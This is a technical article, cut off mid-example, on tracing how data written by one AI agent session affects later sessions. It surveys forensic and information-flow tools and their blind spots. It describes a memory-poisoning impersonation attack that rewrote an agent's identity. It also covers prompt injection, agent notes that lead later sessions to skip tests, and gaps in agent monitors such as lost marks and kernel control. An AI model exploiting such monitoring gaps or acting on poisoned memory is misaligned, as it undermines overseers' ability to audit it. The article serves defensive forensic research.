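# Provenance and taint tracking of agent-written data across sessions

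## How one agent session leaves data for later ones

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it passed through. Taint tracking keeps part of this record automatically by marking data at its source and passing the mark to whatever is computed from it. Security engineers have long used it to check whether hostile input can reach a dangerous operation in a program. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which keep notes and files that can affect runs days or weeks later. When someone discovers that an agent made a mistake during a run, or that an outsider briefly controlled it, they need to know which later files, inputs and decisions descend from that run to decide how much of the work since then to check.

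### Agents, context windows and sessions

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system that lets such a model act. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a language-model-powered entity that can plan and act towards a goal over many rounds.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model produces the name of a tool and an input for it, such as "read file" and "notes.md". An ordinary program around the model, the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this interface as a name and an input going in and a string coming back. The model then makes another call or gives its answer. Because every tool call goes through the harness, the harness can log them all. It has no comparable log of which information in the text the model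 used between calls, which causes most of the difficulty in tracing agents.

The context window is the text a language model can use when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start), all earlier messages, tool results, tool definitions and the response itself. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the current Claude models have room for up to a million. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so harnesses have a reason to keep material on disk and load it only when a task needs it.

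A session is one run of an agent, from an empty context window to its end. A new session starts without the old one's context because the model keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its interface is stateless by default, so the client program sends the full conversation again with each request. The harness provides continuity by keeping a growing list of messages and resending it. Running the model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. When the harness starts a new list, nothing from the old conversation reaches the model unless some program puts it there. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

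In Anthropic's hosted agents, if a harness crashes, a new one can fetch the stored log and resume from the last event. This still counts as one session because the new harness restores the old context. A session also continues through compaction, in which the system replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, because the context window never empties, although it no longer contains much of the original wording.

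Anthropic's walk-through of a session in Claude Code, its coding agent, shows that project instructions, the agent's saved notes, tool names and skill descriptions all load into the context window before the user types anything. Earlier sessions may have written some of that text.

### What outlives a session

The simplest way for one session to leave data for later ones is to write it to notes or instruction files. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, messaging channels and a scheduler. OpenClaw keeps a directory of Markdown files for information such as operating instructions, a persona and a user profile, and it inserts their contents into the context window on every turn. Another file, MEMORY.md, holds long-term facts and decisions, and OpenClaw inserts it in private sessions but not in group ones. The agent can edit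 all of these files, including its own operating instructions, so one session can write a sentence that appears in the instructions of every later session.

Claude Code works similarly. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes CLAUDE.md files, which people write to instruct the agent, from "auto memory", which the agent writes for itself. The distinction isn't strict, because one command has Claude analyse a codebase and draft the first CLAUDE.md. Instruction files like CLAUDE.md are common. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 of them from 1,925 software repositories, covering three coding tools that load them at the start of a session.

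A later session may not receive a file that exists on disk, or may receive only part of it. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the more detailed notes only on demand. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any workspace file after 20,000 characters. OpenClaw's documentation describes its daily logs as read at session start, but they are missing from its list of automatically inserted files, and Shapira and colleagues infer that the agent reads them by following its instruction file. In that case, yesterday's log reaches today's session only if the agent follows that instruction. The same researchers found continuity of memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in practice.

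Code and configuration also remain after a session ends, and they can affect later sessions without any model reading them. The agents in the study had unrestricted shell access, and at times they installed packages or wrote utility scripts to get around an obstacle. Suppose one session changes a setting so that the test command skips a test, and a later session runs the command and gets a clean result. The change has affected what is in the later session's context window, even though the setting itself never entered it.

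A memory store is a database in which an agent saves short texts that later sessions can retrieve. Retrieval normally returns a few entries that match the current query by meaning or keyword, so two sessions with access to the same store can receive quite different parts of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-session example. On day 1, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast from a document. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure. Each session looks harmless in its own log. Stored wording can also differ from the original, because many agents have a model condense their experience into memories instead of keeping the raw record (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, 2026).

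Tickets, e-mails and chat messages are stored in services outside the agent's own machine, where later sessions read them. In some known incidents, agents left messages for later runs. A mailbox can also serve as memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its e-mail and respond where appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. The read/unread mark, stored on an outside server, then carried information from one check of the mailbox to the next.

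Finally, one session can arrange for another through scheduled jobs. OpenClaw has two mechanisms for this. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and tells it to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. A cron job (named after the Unix scheduler) runs at a set time and can run in an isolated session. An agent that writes a to-do list into either one leaves instructions for its later turns or sessions. In the study, agents rarely did this unless their owner directed it, and until a software upgrade on 10 February 2026, cron jobs often failed to run. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much agents can do by scheduling their own work.

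Notes can also outlast the evidence of where their contents came from. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files unchanged until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. It records when a memory file was written, but once the transcript is gone, the timestamp gives little evidence of what the agent had read before writing the note.

### The volume of writing in one study

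*Agents of Chaos* gives an idea of the scale. Twenty researchers interacted with a small group of agents, six of them named in the paper, and tried to make them fail. Its companion web page, *Memory Dashboard* (2026), covers three of the six, Ash, Doug and Mira, and counts 335 sessions and 707 writes and edits to Markdown files over 22 days in February 2026. The page's headline gives 707 as the number of files, but one file can account for many edits. The 22 days are longer than the paper's two-week evaluation. The timeline in the paper's web version runs from 2 to 22 February, and the dashboard shows activity from 1 February.

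That makes about 15 sessions and 32 edits a day, or roughly two edits per session, but activity varied widely. On 1 February Ash ran three sessions that together came to 4,838 turns and 2,489 tool calls; on 4 February it ran 48 sessions. Because a session may be one short exchange or more than a thousand turns, a mark that names the session of origin is precise for some data and very coarse for other data. The edit count also understates what the agents left behind, since it leaves out scripts, settings, e-mails and scheduled jobs. The 335 sessions in sequence make 55,945 pairs of an earlier and a later session, too many to check by hand.

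Of the 707 edits, 71 were to MEMORY.md, and some of those came from an attack. On 11 February someone impersonated Ash's owner and got the agent to rewrite its identity. The Agents of Chaos dashboard preserves two full rewrites of MEMORY.md from that session, ten minutes apart. In the second, the agent is still named "Amber" and the attacker still controls the contents. Ash took back its old name in a separate recovery session, but the dashboard has no overwrite of MEMORY.md from that session, so the saved versions of the file alone don't show the recovery.

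### Source, label and sink in three lines

Three lines of an ordinary program are enough to define the vocabulary of taint tracking:

```
a = read_file("notes.md")
b = "Release plan: " + a
send_email(b)
```

The first line is the source, where tracked data enters. If session 1 wrote notes.md, the tracker attaches the label set {1} to `a`. The second line computes `b` from a fixed phrase and `a`. Under the usual rule, a result gets the union of the labels on its inputs. The fixed phrase has no label, so L(b) = ∅ ∪ {1} = {1}. Data that carries a label is tainted. The third line is the sink, where the tracker checks the label on `b` to see whether tracked data has arrived. The provenance of `b` is more detailed than its label: session 1 wrote the file, and the program read it and joined it to a phrase.

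Both kinds of error can occur even in an example this small. If the second line is `b = "skip" if "flaky" in a else "run"`, the file's text determines which of two fixed words `b` holds, but none of that text is copied into `b`. A tracker that follows only copied data therefore loses the label. If the second line instead computes `b` from twenty files and only one affects the result, the union rule attaches all twenty labels. Nineteen of them are over-tainting because they mark `b` as descended from files that did not affect it.

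In an agent, a call to a language model takes the place of the second line. The model receives the file along with thousands of other tokens and returns new text, and no line of code shows which inputs the model used. Cai and colleagues record this uncertainty in the label, which holds an identifier for the source event, its time and a confidence between 0 and 1. They call propagation explicit if fragments of the source appear in the result, even if altered, and implicit if the source controls the decision to produce the result without appearing in it.

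"Descends from" can have three meanings. Exposure means a recorded path exists by which an earlier session's data could have reached a later one. Carry-over means the later output contains content from the earlier session, copied or reworded. Dependence means the later output or decision would have been different, or less likely, without the earlier data.

The program as first written shows exposure, dependence and carry-over. The version that chooses between "skip" and "run" has exposure and dependence but no carry-over. A program that read notes.md and then e-mailed a fixed greeting would have only exposure. None of the three establishes whether the later step was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause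 an action without supporting any conclusion.

### The agent's own session as the source

Most published systems for agents come from computer security and label text from outsiders. They are designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent will read. Cai and colleagues define a source as any tool whose return value may contain content that an attacker controls. The defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* records whether each memory derives from external observations. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) classify the origins of data as trusted, semi-trusted or external, and label entries that the agent writes itself according to their ancestry. Their system blocks a sensitive action if the memory behind it has an external ancestor whose influence the system rates as strong enough at every step.

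To trace persistence, the continued effect of one session's writes on later sessions, an investigator has to treat the agent's own session as the source. An agent may run a test, misjudge the result and write a wrong note without any outsider being involved. A defence that looks for external ancestors won't stop such a note, and isn't meant to. Much of the machinery can stay the same. Ouyang and Hou already record which earlier entries went into each new one, and that record is useful whether the problem began with an outsider or with the agent. But the label has to name one or more sessions instead of a level of trust, and the sinks have to include not only sensitive actions such as payments but any output or decision the investigator cares about, including a decision to do nothing.

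The drawback is that almost everything in the workspace may carry a label. Text from outsiders is only part of what an agent handles, but nearly every file in a busy agent's workspace has passed through one of its sessions. Under the union rule, if a session edits an instruction file that the harness inserts on every turn, everything that later sessions produce will carry that session's label. After a few hundred sessions, most files would carry most labels. The labels would correctly show exposure but would be close to useless for finding what a particular session changed.

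### An example in six sessions

The following example is small and has a known right answer. An agent works on a software project with an integration test, which checks whether several parts of the program work together.

In session 1, an agent writes in notes.md that the integration test is flaky (it passes on some runs and fails on others for no clear reason) and that later runs should skip it. In session 2, an agent reads the note and writes release.yml, which sets out the steps for publishing a new version, with an instruction to skip the test. A scheduled script, which is an ordinary program and not an agent, then copies release.yml into a template.

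Session 3 starts from the template and saves the sentence "this project releases without integration tests" to the memory store. Session 4 retrieves that memory and does not open a failing test report. Session 4's output shares no wording with the note in notes.md.

Session 5 reads notes.md too, but only fixes a typo elsewhere. Session 6 runs in another workspace and calls the test flaky without having read any of this material.

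```
session 1 -> notes.md -> session 2 -> release.yml -> script
                |          -> template -> session 3
                |          -> memory entry -> session 4
                |
                +-> session 5 (fixes a typo elsewhere)

session 6 (another workspace, no path from session 1)
```

We stipulate that sessions 2, 3 and 4 depend on session 1. Without the note, session 2 would have kept the test in the release, session 3 would not have had the sentence it saved, and session 4 would have opened the report. Session 5 was exposed to session 1's data but did not depend on it, and session 6 is unrelated.

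The agent in session 1 made a claim about one test. By session 3, this had become a general statement about how the project makes releases, which is broader than anything in the note and probably false. The script copies data without making tool calls, so a log of the agents' actions doesn't show the copying. Connecting session 2 to session 3 requires a record of what ordinary processes read and wrote.

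Sessions 4 and 6 are included to mislead anyone who traces influence by matching wording. Session 6 uses the very word "flaky", but session 1 had no influence on it. Session 4 repeats none of the note, yet it failed to do something because of session 1. Session 5 is included to mislead anyone who traces influence by file access, since its log shows the same read of notes.md as session 2's.

The dependence has to be assumed because a real log could not confirm it. The log would record that session 4 retrieved the memory and did not read the test report, whether or not it would have read the report without the memory.

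## Exposure: which processes and files could have passed data on

A log can show whether anything session 1 wrote could have reached session 4, although it cannot confirm dependence. People who investigate computer break-ins have worked on this question for more than twenty years. They may find a damaged file and want to know how the intruder got in, or they may already know that and need a list of everything the intrusion could have affected since.

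### Paths that respect time

The provenance graphs in this field have processes (running programs) and files as their main nodes. An edge from u to v with time t records an event at time t that could have moved data from u to v. A write produces an edge from a process to a file, a read produces an edge from a file to a process, and a launch produces an edge from a parent process to its child. A later session B is exposed to an earlier session A if the graph contains a path from A to B along which the times never decrease:

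```
A -> x1 -> x2 -> ... -> B     with  t1 <= t2 <= ... <= tk
```

The condition on times removes many false paths. Suppose one session reads settings.json at nine o'clock and ends, and another session rewrites the file at noon. A graph that ignored times would include a path from the noon session to the earlier one through the file. The condition removes that path because the write came after the read.

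Even a path whose steps occur in the right order does not prove that data passed along it. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's general vocabulary for describing provenance, represents activities as using some entities and generating others. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the activity of painting used the colour and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from the colour. *PROV-DM* therefore treats a chain of use and generation as necessary but not sufficient for derivation, because the first entity must also have had some influence on the last. It does not specify how to establish that influence.

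In the example, session 5 used notes.md and generated a file with one typo fewer, but the note about the flaky test had no effect on the corrected file. PROV-DM has a weaker relation than derivation, called communication, which holds between two activities when one used something the other generated. A record of reads and writes can establish communication between two sessions, but not derivation. Similarly, Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agents, add only a "candidate" link when content could have flowed from a piece of evidence to a claim but the record contains no judgement on whether the evidence supports or undermines the claim.

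Derivation requires a path, so if the graph is complete and contains no path from session 1 to a later session, nothing in the later session derives from session 1.

### Walking the graph backwards and forwards

BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan built in 2003, constructs the graph from system calls. These are a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read a file, write one or start another program. Ordinary programs need the kernel for all of these, so the log covers even programs whose authors never planned for tracing. BackTracker identifies a file by its inode, the file system's record of the file, which stays the same when the file is renamed. If two processes share memory, BackTracker draws edges between them in both directions because it does not track individual reads and writes of that memory.

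King and Chen concentrated on events that give one object a good deal of control over another, such as changing a file's contents. They deliberately left out some others, such as listing a directory. Strictly speaking, a process that lists a directory depends on every process that ever created a file there, but an intruder can do little through that channel.

The six-session example would produce a log like this one, in which "session 1" stands for all the processes of that session:

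```
 1  session 1  writes  notes.md
 2  session 2  reads   notes.md
 3  session 2  writes  release.yml
 4  session 2  reads   changelog.md
 5  script     reads   release.yml
 6  script     writes  template.yml
 7  session 3  reads   template.yml
 8  session 3  writes  memory store
 9  session 4  reads   memory store
10  session 5  reads   notes.md
11  session 5  writes  readme.md
12  session 6  reads and writes files in another workspace
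```

To find what could have affected session 4, BackTracker starts there and reads the log backwards. It keeps a set of relevant objects, each with a cut-off time after which events can no longer affect the result. Lines 10 to 12 affect nothing in the set. Line 9 adds the memory store with a cut-off of 9, line 8 adds session 3, and lines 7, 6 and 5 add the template, the script and release.yml. Line 4 is excluded because session 2 read the changelog after it had finished release.yml. Lines 3, 2 and 1 then lead through session 2 and notes.md to session 1.

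On one day in March 2003, a machine that King and Chen had left open to attackers logged about 1.2 million events among 155,344 objects. Tracing backward from an altered login program left 5,281 objects, and filters cut these to 24 objects and 28 events, few enough for a person to read. The filters dropped files that no process had written to during the period, small helper processes, and four files that logins and shells access constantly. Dropping files by name is risky because one of them may have been part of the attack. Under the heaviest test load, the logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

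An investigator who already suspects session 1 needs to trace data forward from it. King, Mao and colleagues added forward tracking to BackTracker in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, using the same log. The program reads the log from the beginning and adds an object to a set whenever data could have reached it from an object already in the set. If the set starts with session 1, line 1 adds notes.md and line 2 adds session 2. By the end, the set also contains sessions 3, 4 and 5, along with every file that sessions 2 to 5 wrote after they came into contact with session 1's data.

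The table compares this result with a forward walk over the agents' own tool calls and with the dependence specified in the example. The tool calls do not include the script's copying.

| Session | Walk over system calls | Walk over agents' tool calls only | Depends on session 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | reached | reached | yes |
| 3 | reached | missed | yes |
| 4 | reached | missed | yes |
| 5 | reached | reached | no |
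| 6 | not reached | not reached | no |

The walk over system calls finds all three sessions that depend on session 1. It also finds session 5, which could have received data from session 1 but was not influenced by it. Without the script's two events, the path stops at release.yml and the walk misses sessions 3 and 4.

King and colleagues describe an intruder who logs in and adds a job to the system's schedule. That night, the job slowly scans the network for other machines to attack. Neither the login nor the scan is suspicious enough to set off an alarm by itself, but the graph connects them because the login session wrote to the schedule that started the job. An agent that adds a line to its scheduled checklist leaves the same kind of path in the graph.

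They also extended the graph across machines by matching each network message sent with the message received, using addresses and sequence numbers. This requires a log at both ends, so the graph stops at any service the investigator does not control. In a test with four web servers and 1.6 million events in 20 minutes, they released a worm, detected it on one machine, traced it back to the first infected machine and then followed it forwards to the other two. To limit the forward search, they gave priority to network messages whose effects resembled those they had seen while tracing the worm back. An investigator tracing an agent's mistake has no such pattern to match, because a wrong note may lead to a skipped test in one session and a false summary in the next.

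### Dependence explosion

A long-running process takes in many inputs and produces many outputs, and system calls do not show which input went into which output. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that each output may depend on every earlier input. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, describes how this assumption can produce graphs with millions of nodes. Files that many processes both read and write cause the same problem. The paper's example is .bash_history, where the Unix shell bash saves the commands a user has typed. Each shell reads the file when it starts and writes to it when it exits, so every shell appears to depend on all the shells before it.

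Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a case in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites, received 14 e-mails and clicked a link in one of them that led to a malicious program. The graph showed that Firefox had written the program to disk, but it also showed 225 network connections into Firefox, any of which could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time to the write wrongly identified Google as the source, because Firefox hands file writes to a separate thread that carries them out later.

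Their remedy, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units. Long-running programs mostly consist of a loop that waits for an event and handles it, a structure Lee and colleagues found in all 94 programs they examined. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate node in the graph. It also records when one pass stores work in memory that another pass later handles, as Firefox does with file writes. BEEP finds the loops and these transfers by monitoring the program during a few training runs, then inserts logging instructions into the program's executable file.

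In the Firefox case, this cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and left a single path from the e-mail to the malicious program. In another case, Lee and colleagues traced an attack forwards. With the ordinary log, the trace reached 348 processes and 512 files, because the attacker had edited .bash_history and every later shell had read it. With BEEP, the trace reached four processes and one file. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the logs by about 12% on average. BEEP can miss links between processes and files if the program hands over work in a way that the training runs never exercised.

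This partly carries over to agents. A harness may serve many sessions from one long-running process, so a log of system calls merges them. Dividing the process at session boundaries separates them again, but dividing a session further would not be safe. BEEP could remove the link through .bash_history because a shell reads its history in one pass of the loop and launches programs in others, without using the history to decide what to launch. An agent that reads notes.md keeps the text in its context window, so everything it does afterwards is exposed to the file until the session ends or the text leaves the window.

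MORSE, a system Hossain and colleagues built in 2020, weakens marks as they spread. Each file and process has an integrity value between 0 and 1, and values below 0.5 count as suspicious. When a process reads a file, its value becomes the lower of the two. When a process that MORSE classifies as benign writes to a file, MORSE adds 0.2 to the process's value before passing it to the file. A benign process's own value also recovers over time, as the gap between it and a resting level of 0.75 halves every quarter of a second. A process at 0.15 therefore rises to 0.45 after a quarter of a second and to 0.6 after half a second. MORSE applies neither form of weakening to a process that it classifies as possibly under an attacker's control.

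The justification for attenuation and decay is how software attacks work. Malicious data has to exploit a flaw in a benign program to spread through it, and an attempt usually succeeds or fails within about 50 to 200 milliseconds. To spread through three programs in a row, the data that exploits the first must make it write data that exploits the second, which must then write data that exploits the third. Hossain and colleagues consider such a series extremely unlikely. On recordings of attacks staged for the US defence research agency DARPA, MORSE produced graphs 35 times smaller on average and raised 11.4 times fewer alarms, and it missed no significant attacker activity because of attenuation or decay.

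Neither assumption holds for an agent's notes. A sentence in notes.md can affect the agent without exploiting a flaw, because the agent reads the file in order to act on it. If notes.md has the value 0 and the later sessions and the script are treated as benign, then even without recovery over time, release.yml gets 0.2, the template gets 0.4 and the memory store gets 0.6. The memory store then counts as clean, and MORSE misses session 4, which depends on session 1. Recovery over time would make this worse, because a process that starts at 0 rises above 0.5 after about 0.4 seconds, often before a language model has finished its reply. An investigator could switch off the weakening by classifying every agent process as suspicious, but that would bring back the full explosion.

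Other researchers have built systems that search provenance graphs for attacks and raise alarms automatically. Recent studies had reported nearly perfect detection, but Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, implemented eight leading systems in a common framework, identified nine shortcomings and concluded that the systems were not viable for practical deployment. Detecting an attack among millions of harmless events is harder than following edges from a session that someone has already identified. The gap between published scores and practical use is still a reason for caution about figures like MORSE's, which come from 13 staged attacks.

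### Agent-Warden's four rules

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of tracking to language-model agents. It runs inside the Linux kernel through eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small, automatically checked programs to kernel events. Unlike BackTracker, which logs events and works out the paths afterwards, Agent-Warden updates marks while the machine is running. It also sends a record of each relevant event to an ordinary program that assembles the graph.

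Each process and file has one mark, which is either on or off. The agent's main process starts with the mark on, and four rules spread it:

- From a process to its child: a new process inherits its parent's mark. If a process replaces its own program with another, as a shell does when it hands over to a different tool, it keeps the mark. All threads of a process share one mark, so handing work from one thread to another does not lose it.
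- From a process to a file: when a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file's inode receives the mark. Renaming the file leaves the mark in place, because the inode stays the same.
- From a file to its reader: when an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process receives the mark. The reader need not have any connection with the agent.
- From an exiting child to its parent: when a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark, whether or not the parent used anything the child produced.

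Cui and colleagues describe the last rule as a deliberate over-approximation. Agents often run a short script that does one thing and exits, and without the rule, the script's effect on the program that launched it could be missing from the graph. Agent-Warden checks that each file operation succeeded before it updates a mark, so a refused write or an empty read does not create a false edge.

The rules fit into one formula. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones with a place for every process and file, and let C be a square table that is all zeros except for a single 1, in the row of the object the data comes from and the column of the object it goes to. After each event,

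```
τ(t+1) = τ(t) OR ( τ(t) ⊗ C(t) )
```

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition and "and" in place of multiplication. When session 2 reads notes.md, the 1 is in the row for notes.md and the column for session 2. Session 2's new mark is therefore on if its old mark was on or if the mark of notes.md was on. Since events arrive in order, the marks follow only paths that respect time.

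The formula can change a zero to a one but never back. If a later session deletes only the sentence about the flaky test from notes.md, the file keeps its mark, and every session that reads the corrected file still counts as exposed to session 1.

With one mark per object, an investigator also cannot tell which session the data came from. Cui and colleagues use the agent's main processes as starting points, so every session they monitor has the mark from the beginning. To use the same rules for persistence, an investigator would have to start from session 1 alone or keep a separate mark for each session. For the 335 sessions on the *Agents of Chaos* dashboard, separate marks would take 335 bits, about 42 bytes, per process or file.

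### The test and its costs

The test used one scripted scenario. An agent launched a shell script, which wrote a temporary file and renamed it with the mv command. A second script, which had been running independently without its own tracing, then launched the cat command to read the renamed file. Agent-Warden followed the mark from the agent to the first script, into the file, through the renaming and into cat. When cat exited, the last rule marked the second script, which linked its later write to a log file back to the agent.

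Cui and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two kinds of processor. They inspected the graphs by hand and found the complete chain in all 120 runs. Because the scenario was the same every time, this shows that the program behaves consistently but doesn't estimate how often it would miss a path in varied work. The test also did not measure how many unrelated processes Agent-Warden would mark on a busy machine, an error that a rule like the last one makes more likely.

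Cui and colleagues ran the same scenario under Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's model calls and tool calls from inside the application. The Langfuse trace stopped at the file, because nothing carried its trace identifier from the file to the independent reader. Langfuse can connect separate programs if each one explicitly passes the identifier along, and Cui and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of that instrumentation. Langfuse does record prompts and model calls, which Agent-Warden does not.

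Agent-Warden added little overhead when Cui and colleagues tested it on a synthetic workload that created processes, ran commands and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times in quick succession. Across 90 rounds, it lengthened the running time by 0.2% or 1.1% on a desktop processor, depending on how it stored the marks, and by 3.5% on a slower ARM processor. The additional load on the kernel was between 0.6% and 3.7%. On the desktop, the variation between rounds was larger than the average slowdown.

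### Marks that disappear and marks that spread too far

The most serious limit for tracing across sessions is how long the marks last. Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to the kernel's in-memory copy of the inode. When the kernel discards that copy to free memory, or the machine restarts, the mark is lost even though the file remains on disk. In the test, Agent-Warden still made the connection when a process read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished, but an agent's notes may go unread for days. If someone reboots the machine between sessions 1 and 2, session 2 reads notes.md as an unmarked file, and the chain is missing from then on.

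Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks with the files on disk or in an external database, and leave this to future work. BackTracker avoids the problem because it can join its logs across restarts and compute the paths on request. But in its heaviest test, the log grew by 1.2 gigabytes a day, and searching it took almost three hours on a computer of the time.

Agent-Warden also covers only processes and regular files. It does not follow data through pipes, network connections, shared memory or files that a program maps into its memory. In the example, session 3 is linked to session 4 through the memory store. Agent-Warden marks session 4 if the store is a regular file that both sessions access through ordinary reads and writes, but not if it is a database server that they reach over a network connection. Cui and colleagues also assume that neither the agent nor an attacker controls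 the kernel, which is doubtful for an agent with administrator rights on its own machine.

The rule for exiting children causes the opposite error. Suppose one scheduler launches all six sessions on the same machine. When session 1 ends, the rule marks its parent, the scheduler. Under the first rule, every session the scheduler launches afterwards inherits the mark, including session 6, which works in another workspace and has read nothing that session 1 wrote. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule produces false positives when the parent does not use the child's output. They also note that if a process has lost its original parent, the mark can go to systemd, the program that starts most background services on Linux. Under the published rules, any service systemd launched after that would carry the mark too. To mark sessions 2 to 5 and leave session 6 clear, as the example intends,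 an investigator would have to exempt the scheduler and systemd from the rule.

### Connecting system events with the model

A graph of reads and writes does not show why an agent acted. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The same system call may carry out a user's request or result from a false entry in the agent's memory, and a log of low-level events looks the same in both cases.

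AgentSight, another monitoring system based on eBPF, deals with part of this problem. According to Cui and colleagues, it captures decrypted traffic between the agent and its language model, along with files opened, processes launched and network activity. It links a model's reply to a process if the reply contains a command and the process starts shortly afterwards with the same arguments, below the agent in the process tree. A second language model then interprets the combined record.

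In the example, AgentSight could show which model reply in session 2 led to the edit of release.yml, while Agent-Warden could show only that a marked process wrote the file. But AgentSight's design, as Cui and colleagues describe it, does not specify how to trace data from a written file to an independent program that reads it later, and both the script's copy and session 3 come after such a read. AgentSight also infers its links from timing and matching text, which can produce errors when several similar commands run at once, whereas each read or write edge in Agent-Warden corresponds to an operation that took place. Cui and colleagues regard the two systems as complementary.

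Li and colleagues put both kinds of information into one graph. Its nodes include the agent's goals, context, reasoning and decisions, as well as tools, code and stored memories. An audit starts from a suspicious point, traces back to the source and forward to the effects, then checks properties such as who authorised each step. They implemented it for OpenClaw and report that it reconstructed four composite attacks, including one in which a memory poisoned in one session led to tool misuse in another. A context node narrows the exposure from everything the process read to everything the model received, but it does not show whether the model used a particular sentence.

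### When every session is a descendant

Even a perfect record of reads and writes loses its value if all sessions share a file. Suppose every session reads notes.md when it starts and adds a line before it ends. Once session i has written its line, all later sessions are exposed to it. In a series of n sessions, session i therefore has n − i descendants, and the total number of exposed pairs is

```
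(n - 1) + (n - 2) + ... + 1 + 0  =  n(n - 1)/2
```

This is the number of all pairs of an earlier and a later session. If the 335 sessions on the *Agents of Chaos* dashboard had all shared such a file, the graph would have marked all 55,945 pairs. An investigator looking for the effects of session 1 would have got a list of all 334 later sessions, which the session dates alone would have given them.

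A memory store has the same effect if the graph treats it as one file. If session 3 saves a sentence about releases and session 40 retrieves only a user's preferred date format, the graph still counts session 40 as exposed to session 3 because both opened the same database.

Spreading the notes over several files only delays saturation. Suppose a workspace has m files, and each session reads one of them at random and then writes to one of them at random. Session 1 marks one file. When x files carry the mark, the next session picks it up with probability x/m and then writes to an unmarked file with probability (m − x)/m. On average, it takes m²/(x(m − x)) sessions to mark one more file. Adding these waiting times for x = 1 up to m − 1 gives the average number of sessions until every file carries the mark:

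```
2m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(m - 1))
```

For 20 files, this is about 142 sessions, or nine to ten days at the dashboard's average rate of 15 sessions a day. After that, reading any of the files exposes a session to session 1. Most real sessions read and write more than one file, so this point would come sooner.

When King and Chen compared backward and forward tracking in 2003, they noted that if an intruder changes the password file, every user who later logs in reads it, and every file those users then modify counts as possibly contaminated. BackTracker's filters leave heavily shared files out of the graph. That is reasonable for a list of past logins, which rarely helps explain how an intruder got in. But in an agent's workspace, the most heavily shared files are the notes, instructions and memory store, and leaving them out would remove the main routes by which one session affects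 another.

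## Labels that follow values inside an agent

A graph of reads and writes cannot distinguish session 2, which acted on the note about the flaky test, from session 5, which read the same file and fixed a typo elsewhere. Telling them apart requires a tracker inside the session that labels each value the agent reads, computes or writes. Information-flow control adds rules that allow or refuse actions according to those labels. The systems CaMeL and FIDES apply it to agents to stop prompt injection, but the labels could identify sessions just as well.

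### Labels and their joins

The theory goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every value has a label, and the labels have an order, written ⊑. A value with label ℓ may flow to a place with label m only if ℓ ⊑ m. A result computed from two values gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels made from sets of people. A confidentiality label lists everyone who may read a value. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both, so the join of the two labels is their intersection. An integrity label lists everyone who may have written a value. If Ana and Ben may have written one document, and Ben and Carla the other, all three may have contributed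 to the summary, so the join is the union.

A session label is an integrity label with sessions in place of people. One label lies below another if the other set contains it, and the join is the union rule from the three-line program:

```
∅ ⊑ {1} ⊑ {1, 2}          {1} ⊔ {2} = {1, 2}
```

A security system restricts what data each sink accepts. For example, a payment accepts only data labelled ∅. An investigator measuring persistence would instead let the action go ahead and record the label.

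### Explicit and implicit flow

In an explicit flow, an assignment copies a value or computes a new one from it, as when a program joins the text of notes.md to a fixed phrase. In an implicit flow, a value determines which branch of the program runs, and the branch changes something else. To follow implicit flows, a tracker keeps a program-counter label for the current point in the program. Inside a branch, this label includes the label of the condition, and the tracker adds it to the label of every variable assigned there. If the text of notes.md decides whether `b = "skip"` runs, `b` gets the label {1} when the assignment runs.

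This is not enough if the information lies in an assignment that did not run. In the following four lines, `note` has the label {1}, and the tracker works only while the program is running:

```
1  keep = True
2  skip = True
3  if "flaky" in note: keep = False
4  if keep: skip = False
```

| | Note contains "flaky" | Note does not contain "flaky" |
|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | `keep` is False, label {1} | `keep` is True, label ∅ |
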